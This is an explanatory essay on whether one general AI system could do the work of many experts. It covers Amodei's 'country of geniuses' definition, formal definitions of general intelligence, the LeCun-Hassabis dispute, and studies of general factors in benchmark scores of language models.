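# Can General Intelligence Be Packaged into a Single AI System, and How Fast Would Change Follow?

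## The claim that one AI system could do the work of many experts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could be only a few years away. He uses the phrase for an AI system that would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies at once, each able to work on its own task. Many forecasts of rapid economic and scientific change rest on this idea or a similar one. They share the single-system picture, the view that one general AI system, copied many times, could replace expert workers across most fields.

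The phrase comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, where he defines what he calls "powerful AI". He prefers that term to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more common label for AI with broad human-level ability, because he finds "AGI" imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, repeats the definition word for word.

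### Models, copies and agents

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the process of finding good weights. For a large language model (LLM), the type behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, the training program takes a passage of text and has the model predict the next word. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more likely, and repeats this across a vast amount of text. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where they can reward it for correct solutions.

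When a model runs, its weights stay fixed, and the computer applies them to whatever task a user has set. Each running instance is a copy, and many copies can use one set of weights at once. An agent is a copy connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening web pages, running programs or sending messages. It works in a loop, taking a step, reading the result and choosing the next step, until it completes the task or stops without completing it.

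A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, object that benchmarks typically reward solving well-specified problems, whereas people often show their intelligence most clearly when goals conflict and information is missing. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve problems like those in the test, but weaker evidence that it can do a job.

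A company can pay to train an AI model once, then copy the file that stores its skills onto as many chips as it can get. Every copy starts with all of the original's abilities, and each additional one costs only the chips and electricity needed to run it. Nobody can copy a surgeon's skill out of their brain, so each new surgeon has to go through the same years of training.

### What counts as powerful AI

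Amodei's six-part definition of powerful AI starts with ability. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.

It also has every interface a remote worker has, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and internet access. It can do anything they permit, such as ordering materials, directing experiments and instructing people. Amodei adds that it does all of this more skilfully than the most capable humans in the world. Read strictly, that is a higher bar than beating Nobel laureates in most fields.

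The system can also work independently. A user can give it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it does the work as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

The remaining two parts concern the number of copies and their speed. The computers that trained the model can afterwards run millions of copies of it, a figure Amodei matched to the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as human colleagues do. The speed range is less bold than it sounds, because Amodei took it from the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models run more slowly and better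 chips run faster, and up to then the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

The "country" comes from multiplying the number of copies by their speed. One million copies at 10 times human speed could do as much thinking in an hour as 10 million people, and at 100 times human speed as much as 100 million. The 50 million geniuses in Amodei's 2026 thought experiment about national security fall within that range. The multiplication holds only if the work divides cleanly and no copy has to wait, and the definition includes a warning that the physical world or other software may respond too slowly for the system to use its full speed.

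Amodei's definition of powerful AI is looser than his slogan, a "country of geniuses", suggests. He writes of "an AI model" but adds that it "might involve several interacting models" and might have a different architecture from today's LLMs. He also allows for groups of copies that developers have fine-tuned, meaning trained a little further, for particular tasks. So a biology model, a programming model and a third model that passes work between them could together count as powerful AI. Few people would guess this from the slogan or from press accounts such as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which describes machines with "Nobel Prize-winning genius across numerous sectors". The difference matters for forecasting because, if the country of geniuses is a team of specialists, somebody has to build each specialist, and a breakthrough in one field is a poorer guide to when the next field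 will follow.

The ambition is much older than the term AGI. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term, goes back to 1947, when Alan Turing proposed machines that could do any job of a human computer, then a person who calculated for a living, "in one ten-thousandth of the time". A concept closer to the claim in this section is the drop-in remote worker, an AI agent that can take over a computer-based job as a new employee would, without anyone redesigning the work around it. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, popularized the term in his long forecast *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2* summarizes his argument that a few more years of growth in computing capacity would let companies run as many as 100 million human-equivalent workers of this kind. Aschenbrenner also argues that automating AI research would be enough to speed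 up AI progress massively, even if AI did not automate every job.

### The argument in five premises

Amodei argues informally that a general system would lead to rapid change, and his argument depends on five premises. General intelligence here means the ability to perform well, or to learn to do so, across a wide range of tasks.

1. General intelligence is a real capacity.
2. One AI system can acquire it.
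3. Companies can copy that system cheaply, and the work of the copies adds up.
4. The system can do whole jobs, and not only separate tasks within them.
5. Expert labour is what limits the pace of economic and scientific change.

Therefore, once such a system exists, change will be fast.

Amodei supports some of these premises better than others. He more or less assumes that general intelligence is real. In a footnote, he uses "intelligence" to mean a general problem-solving capability and mentions that some researchers see only a collection of separate abilities, while others find a general factor (a single statistical dimension that best summarises scores on many different tests). He leaves the matter there as "a debate for another time". He does argue that one system can acquire general intelligence, based on the scaling laws, according to which AI systems get predictably better at essentially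 every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. This is real evidence, but it covers only the skills people have found a way to measure.

That an AI system can be copied cheaply hardly needs an argument, but the claim that the copies could together do the work of many experts does, and Amodei supports it mostly by analogy with human colleagues. He calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans", but also warns that writing all of the code and doing a software engineer's whole job are "very different things", since engineers also test, manage computing systems and revise products. His view of expert labour is more guarded than the slogan. He rejects both instant transformation and the view that extra intelligence would add very little. Because experiments and other physical steps take time, his guess for biology is 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to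 10 years, and he strongly doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one.

The argument depends on several claims and fails if any one of them is false. If general intelligence is just a name for a set of unrelated skills, there is no single capacity to build, and success in programming is little evidence that AI will succeed in chemistry. If the capacity is real but no single system can have it, developers must build expertise field by field, and change will arrive field by field too. If copies of a system all make the same mistake or spend their time waiting for one another, the millionth copy will contribute almost nothing. If the system can do tasks but not whole jobs, people will still have to do the rest, and the work will move at their speed. And if a shortage of expert labour isn't what limits progress, even a large number of AI experts will spend most of their time waiting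 for cell cultures to grow and permits to be approved.

A premise can also be partly true and still support a weaker conclusion. A system that can do most kinds of expert work, with some odd gaps, would still change the fields outside those gaps. If expert labour limits software and mathematics much more than it limits medicine, software and mathematics will speed up first, perhaps by a lot, while new drugs will take closer to as long as they do now. Aschenbrenner uses a narrower premise. He needs the system to do only one whole job, that of an AI researcher, and relies on the resulting progress to produce AI that can do the others. His forecast therefore depends more on what happens after the first such system is built.

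If each of the five premises in the chain had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. These figures are probably too low, because the premises are not independent. A system that can do whole jobs in many fields, for example, has almost certainly acquired something like general intelligence already. The figures also don't estimate the chance of rapid change, because a collection of specialised systems, none of them general, might speed up science just as much.

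### Where AI stands in December 2026, and the main camps

At the start of 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, could complete with 50% reliability tasks that take humans about four hours. December's models go well beyond that. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies, and that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued "for only a year or two longer". His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".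 Pressed on whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report of the briefing quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). By November, Amodei was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". That is much of the way to his definition of powerful AI, but it leaves open how many domains remain and whether ability in a domain amounts to doing the jobs in it.

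Amodei and Aschenbrenner are among those who accept nearly all of the single-system picture and expect such a system soon. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that the first large language models were already general and that a system's level of intelligence is a separate matter. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI but has given a longer timeline. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate in January as five to ten years, and The Decoder reported that by Google's developer conference later that year he thought it could possibly come within five. Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI well before the large companies adopted the term, told Musser that current systems still lack something essential. Goertzel thinks they lack a creative spark, and Bach thinks they lack the ability to learn from far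 less reading.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" (quoted in Fast Company, 2025), arguing that humans are specialists too and cannot imagine the problems they are unable to grasp. Fletcher and Khan doubt that a single model is the right thing to look at, and ask which combination of models, tools and institutions could produce general intelligence at scale. Gradualists expect AI to arrive "in fits and starts" (jasmi.news), and expect the world to look much the same the day after a company declares AGI as it did the day before.

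## What it means to call an intelligence general

People who argue about whether general intelligence is a real capacity often mean different things by "general", and the question is hard to judge until someone defines the word. The table below applies four senses of it to three cases: a chemistry professor; AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016; and a current frontier model (one of the most capable on the market), such as GPT-6 Astra.

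| Sense of "general" | What it means | Professor | AlphaGo | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Can learn anything a computer could compute | No | No | No |
| Broad | Is good at many different kinds of task | Yes | No | Yes, with odd gaps |
| Quick to learn | Picks up new skills from little experience | Yes | No | Partly |
| Bundled | Is one product that does most of what buyers want | Not a product, but employers hire people this way | No | Increasingly |

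Hardly anyone would dispute the top row, yet a good deal of the public argument has been about it.

### A formula for universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence without using humans as the standard. They summarized psychologists' definitions as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed that idea mathematically.

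In their setup, an agent, which could be a person or a program, sends actions to an environment. The environment returns observations and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

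The formula adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe, with the total reward in each capped at 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A trillion random coin flips have no such shortcut.
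- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A generalist that earns only 0.5 in each scores about 0.063, more than 60 times as much.

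This is why Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one. AlphaGo would do no better than Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter were unsure how humans would score, since much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might not be far behind. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the top score. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

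Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language used. Switching languages can change which of two agents scores higher, though Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for very capable agents. A bigger problem for forecasting economic change is that an environment's weight depends on how short its program is, not on whether anyone cares about it. A chemistry professor's expertise might hardly affect their score, because a laboratory is a complicated environment.

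### The no-free-lunch theorem

Critics of general intelligence often cite a theorem that seems to rule out a universal learner. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a simple version for classification, the task of putting the right label on each input. If every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, then every algorithm will, on average, mislabel the same share of the inputs whose labels it has not seen. That share is (k − 1)/k with k possible labels, or one half with two.

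Three mushrooms, A, B and C, can each be edible or poisonous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess C's. If A is edible and B is poisonous, two of the eight labellings fit, one with C edible and one with C poisonous, so any guess is right in exactly one of them. The same is true for the other three combinations of A and B. Across all eight labellings, every learner therefore gets C right four times, whether it copies B's label, always guesses "poisonous" or uses expert knowledge of mushrooms.

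The weak point is the assumption that all eight labellings are equally likely. On that assumption, A and B are no guide to C, even if all three grew on the same log and look identical. Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how strange this is. After a thousand years of blue skies, a person who made the same assumption would have to think a green sky as likely as a blue one tomorrow.

Real problems have patterns, and one way to measure a pattern is to see how far a computer can compress the data. Random data barely compress, since at most about one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets and found that most shrank far below the size random labels would need. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as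 airline delays and advertising clicks, into images. Networks designed for computer vision still found structure in them, although the tables looked nothing like photographs.

That is good evidence that one kind of network can learn many subjects, but weaker evidence that a single trained model can handle them all. The same design can work well for both airline delays and photographs even if each task needs a copy with its own weights.

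Even in a structured world, a very general learner may fail on cases that its training data did not represent. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the sixteen binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight, all labelled 0, settles on the simplest rule, "always 0", and gets the other eight wrong. If it sees a random selection instead, it will very probably find the real rule.

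The theorem still shows that every learner needs some assumptions about the world. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that people can learn some things so fast because they are born with several such assumptions, for example that objects don't suddenly vanish and that other creatures act towards goals. But the theorem gives no reason to think that chemistry and law need different assumptions, or that one system couldn't have enough of the right ones for both.

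### Breadth, quick learning and bundling

Breadth is the sense of "general" closest to everyday speech. A chemistry professor can also write a reference, plan a holiday and follow a film, while AlphaGo can only play Go. Some researchers think AI already meets this standard. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses, David Danks and co-authors argue that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

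It is hard to decide which tasks count and how many are enough. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that runs from "emerging" to "superhuman" AGI and rated ChatGPT "emerging". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* pointed out that the researchers did not specify which tasks to test, or how many separate a narrow system from a general one.

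Chollet thinks that counting skills is a mistake because a developer can produce skill with enough data. A program could store a vast number of situations from a video game, each paired with a good move, and look up the closest match to whatever is on the screen. With unlimited data, it could master the game and still be useless at anything else. OpenAI Five, a less extreme case, trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. A person's skill at chess is a sign of general ability because people have to learn chess using abilities that work on other things too, but the same inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill another way.

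Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope, or range, of tasks, taking into account priors (what the system knows at the start), experience (the practice it gets) and generalization difficulty (how far the test situations differ from the practice ones). If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. On this definition, generality is always relative to a chosen scope, and Chollet chooses the tasks humans can do. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at many sports, but that doesn't mean a human body could cope on Venus.

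To measure this kind of intelligence, he created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for people, but AI models failed them for years. By September 2026 the original version was nearly saturated, according to *PotARCin* (2026), which tested whether a model that solves a puzzle can also reuse the rule in closely related ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared costs as well as scores and found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, which makes them far from equally intelligent by Chollet's definition.

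A definition of intelligence can also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC might measure a talent for one class of puzzle. The warning seems fair, and it applies to any single benchmark.

AlphaGo fails the quick-learning test because it needed millions of positions from human games, and then a great many games against itself, to learn one game. The frontier model is harder to judge. It can often pick up an unfamiliar format or rule from a handful of examples, but it gained that ability from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. According to The Decoder, LeCun wrote on LinkedIn in 2026 that real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, and that current language models don't have it. Inefficient learning may matter less to a company than to a theorist, because the company pays for the training once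 and spreads the cost over every copy. It becomes a bigger problem where data are scarce, as they are with the habits of a particular laboratory or a research question that nobody has answered.

The bundled sense of general intelligence sets aside the science of intelligence. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning objects released but that doesn't exist. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* is very sympathetic to this view but argues that AGI still makes sense as a product. "Processing words" isn't a single natural ability either, but everyone knows what a word processor is, and word processors changed secretarial work enormously without covering all of it. AGI in this sense would be a machine that covers enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone.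 Employers already buy human abilities in bundles, which is why the same chemistry professor gives lectures, runs a laboratory and sits on committees.

A bundle can have anything inside it, however, including the kind of specialist team that Amodei's definition allows, and its customers might never notice.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun's description of general intelligence as "complete BS" led to a public argument with Hassabis in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at length. LeCun's case goes roughly like this:

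1. People use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence.
2. Human intelligence is highly specialised.
3. It seems general to humans only because they cannot see their own blind spots.
4. So the concept of general intelligence makes no sense.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that humans are specialised. LeCun's everyday example is chess, at which he says "we suck". A good chess program explores an enormous tree of possible moves, and people don't have the memory to do that. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

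LeCun also compares the number of possible visual tasks with the number of functions brains can represent. If a million nerve fibres, about as many as in one optic nerve, each carry a signal that is either on or off, they can form 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A simple visual task, such as deciding whether a picture contains a cat, assigns yes or no to each pattern. As with the mushrooms, each pattern doubles the number of possible tasks, which makes 2^(2^1,000,000). If the brain has 10^14 connections and 32 bits are enough to describe each one, a complete description of a brain takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so brains can represent at most 2^(3.2×10^15) different functions. The number of possible tasks is far larger, since its exponent has 301,030 digits and the exponent for brains has 16.

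The arithmetic is right, and it shows that no brain is universal, and neither is any finite machine. A computer with a billion times the brain's storage would raise the 16-digit exponent to 25 digits and still miss practically every function. The count also doesn't show that brains miss anything people want. Nearly all of those functions are patternless lists of answers that no employer will ever need, and writing down just one would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The chess example is much better evidence that brains miss something people want, because people care about chess and a cheap program plays it better than any human.

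Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepts one part of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argues that the architecture of a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation.

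This defence blurs the distinction Hassabis had just drawn, because being able to learn anything computable is universality with the practical limits removed. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite memory, time and attention, and under those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. The appeal to Turing machines also proves too little. As 4gravitons observes, existing computers already have these abilities, and they are plainly not what people working on AGI are after. An old laptop with enough extra storage could run any program, but someone would still have to write it.

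Hassabis has a better argument. He points out that humans invented chess, developed science and built the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is highly specialised, but he is struck by the same fact and gives piano-playing and linear algebra as examples. An intelligence that can do so much it did not evolve to do is broad, and it can learn new things quickly. Societies deserve some of the credit, since no single person could design a 747 from scratch, but each engineer still had to learn a subject that no ancestor had needed.

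LeCun is right that human intelligence isn't universal, but it can still be general in a useful sense, as Hassabis argues. Their positions are closer than the insults suggest, since both accept that finite systems specialise. The remaining question is how wide a range one system can cover.

### Whether "general" names a single quantity

An intelligence could be broad without having more of any one thing than a narrow intelligence has. Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the term AGI partly for this reason. They sort existing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks are everything, everything humans can do, or just the important part of either. They reject all of them. They argue that Legg and Hutter's definition is infeasible because no finite system could do well in so many environments. Hassabis's definition,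 "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", is inconsistent in their view because they don't regard human abilities as general. They also argue that OpenAI's definition, based on most economically valuable work, can't be assessed because the list of tasks to test would never stop growing.

Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They leave open what counts as useful.

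Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, with a fixed amount of energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform one that tries to handle an unlimited number. Training on several tasks at once can also make a model worse at some of them. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, did so well because its developers designed it for that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry.

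The energy argument works against universality, but the single-system picture is about a finite range of expert work. Within that range, the argument holds only to the extent that tasks have little in common. If learning chemistry also makes a model better at biology, it needs less separate training in biology. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help one another, so the argument depends on how often they do compared with how often they interfere. Their own goal is a system that could quickly learn to beat humans at everything humans do. Such a system would be at least as disruptive as most versions of AGI, though they doubt it would be a single model.

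In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to placing intelligence on a scale. They treat intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are many goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary, so an overall score depends on choices that others could reasonably make differently.

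Whether a person or a model scores higher overall can depend on how the tests are weighted. Suppose a model gets 95 on written exams and 40 on running an unfamiliar experiment, while a professor gets 80 and 75. The professor wins by 77.5 to 67.5 if the two tests count equally, but the model wins by 84 to 79 if exams make up 80% of the total, and neither weighting is wrong.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to mistakes that few humans would make. An image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They don't think such a mistake proves that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that humans lack it. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that an AI has the other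 abilities that tend to go with a high score in people.

Arbitrary weights are less of a problem for forecasts of rapid change. If the model in the example had scored 95 on the exams and 90 on the experiment, it would have beaten the professor under any weighting. Amodei's definition of powerful AI likewise compares the system with top experts across most relevant fields, without adding up the results. The weights matter when a system is ahead in some fields and behind in others, as AI systems have been so far. They would also matter less if abilities rose and fell together, because then most reasonable weightings would put systems in roughly the same order.

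Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further and argues that some abilities work against each other. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American. Young children's minds change quickly, which lets them learn fast and flexibly but also makes them poor long-term planners. Gopnik expects similar limits in machines.

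Trade-offs like this are probably real, but they limit a person more than they limit a company with many copies of a model. A four-year-old can't become a careful planner for the afternoon, but a company can tell one copy to explore unusual ideas and another to check them, or fine-tune two versions for the two roles. If the company needs a separately trained version for every kind of work, though, it has a team of specialists rather than a single general system.

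### Which sense the single-system picture needs

The single-system picture does not require universal intelligence or a single scale for ranking every mind. A country of geniuses could fail at practically all of LeCun's 2^(2^1,000,000) functions and still cure diseases.

A general intelligence needs breadth across most of the work that experts do. It also needs to be fairly good at learning quickly, because expert work regularly involves problems that no training set contains, and research consists almost entirely of such problems. Frontier models already have this breadth, with some gaps, but how quickly they learn is more open to dispute.

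Bundling would be enough for a business that only wants to buy one tool instead of hiring several people. But a bundle can grow one specialist at a time, so it doesn't support a forecast that expert work in general will soon speed up. That forecast depends on abilities being connected, so that a model that improves at mathematics and programming also tends to improve at chemistry and law.

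## Whether AI abilities rise and fall together

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks cover different subjects. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago and still disagree about its cause. AI scores might rise together because the abilities behind them are connected, or only because companies work on all of them at once.

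### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, g, for general intelligence, affected performance on all of them. Later researchers found the same pattern in many cultures and in several other species, including orangutans, dogs and deer (Ilić and Gignac, 2024, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*).

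A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together, with 1 meaning perfectly and 0 meaning not at all. People's scores on a wide range of mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, so a vocabulary score is a useful but unreliable guide to someone's spatial skills.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to extract a general factor from a table of scores. It works like this:

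1. Rescale every test so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 1. No test then counts for more just because it has more marks.
2. Find the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the test-takers out the most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first component.
3. Find the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variance and has no correlation with the first. This is the second component. Continue until there are as many components as tests.

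When all the tests correlate positively, the first component gives every test a positive weight, so it is roughly an average. Its share of the total variance measures how well one number summarizes the whole table.

If there are k tests and every pair correlates at r, the share is easy to work out. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the total is k. The tests are interchangeable, so each gets the same weight, 1/√k. The weighted sum then has a variance of 1 + (k − 1)r, and dividing by the total gives:

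First component's share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.82, the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.82) / 5, or about 86%, of the variance. With five unrelated tests, it accounts for 20%. If the correlations differ from pair to pair, putting their average into the formula gives the lowest share the first component could have. For a dozen human tests correlated at 0.45, the share would be about 50%, the top of the 40 to 50% range that Ilić and Gignac report for general factors in people.

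The formula also shows that a high percentage can mislead when there are few tests. If two tests correlate at only 0.5, the first component still explains 75% of the variance. Some researchers instead use factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the variance specific to each test, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those from PCA.

A large first component doesn't explain why the tests correlate. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes it. Many psychologists accept that the pattern exists but doubt that the capacity does. Godfrey Thomson argued for one alternative in 1916, that tests might correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities.

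Suppose people have 100 unrelated small skills and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Psychologists find roughly that correlation in real people, yet nobody in the example has a general ability. Scores could also correlate because skills help each other develop, as reading helps a child learn history.

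A summary can be useful even if it isn't a cause. A consumer price index, for example, tracks the cost of living but doesn't raise prices. Human g predicts job performance and educational attainment, and the versions of it that researchers extract from quite different sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95.

### General factors in AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used 12 tests in subjects including arithmetic, common sense, history, law and medicine. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

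That is a stronger general factor than people have, probably partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores very reliable. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a good human battery, with nothing on spatial ability. But reliability can't explain the whole difference, because the six shortest tests still had an average correlation of 0.63. Ilić and Gignac avoided calling their factor intelligence. They thought it might reflect achievement, meaning what the models had absorbed in training, rather than an ability to handle new problems.

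Their models were mostly small and are now long out of date, but newer ones show much the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models tested on them. The median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank in programming almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test. Some of these correlations rest on only a few models, since few models have been tested on every benchmark.

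Epoch AI uses this agreement to justify its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. It compares the index to an IQ test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, acknowledges that a single number omits some information. One model may be better at programming and worse at understanding images than another with the same score.

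Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025) examines what the index leaves out. The first principal component explained about half the variance in benchmark scores and had a positive weight on every benchmark. The exact share is uncertain because Burnham had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at operating software as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

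Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He gathered scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 of them had results on all five of his main benchmarks. For those 19, the first component held 90% of the variance. He then divided the models by release date and used four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
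| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began with the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer's explanation is that companies had all been taking the same approach, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise.

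The fall to 64% is very weak evidence, because four models are too few to tell a real change from chance, as Krakauer acknowledges. He puts more weight on the two middle periods, each with five benchmarks and seven models, between which the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. He argues that progress over time can't explain that drop, since models hardly improve within six months. But the earlier of the two periods lasted 13 months, which gave models more time to improve at everything. That raises the first component's share even if companies specialise just as much.

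Later data also suggest that the general factor has not faded. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 96 model configurations (models with a particular setting for how long they reason) from a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. All 96 had scores on the same 12 benchmarks, which included professional tasks and long computer tasks as well as academic questions. The first component still accounted for 79% of the variance.

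Krakauer also suggests that AI abilities trade off against each other once the general factor is accounted for. After he removed the first component from his five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The arithmetic would produce this result whether or not better programming comes at the expense of knowledge. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. A model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must therefore be below it on others, which, with five benchmarks, forces the average correlation to about −1/4.

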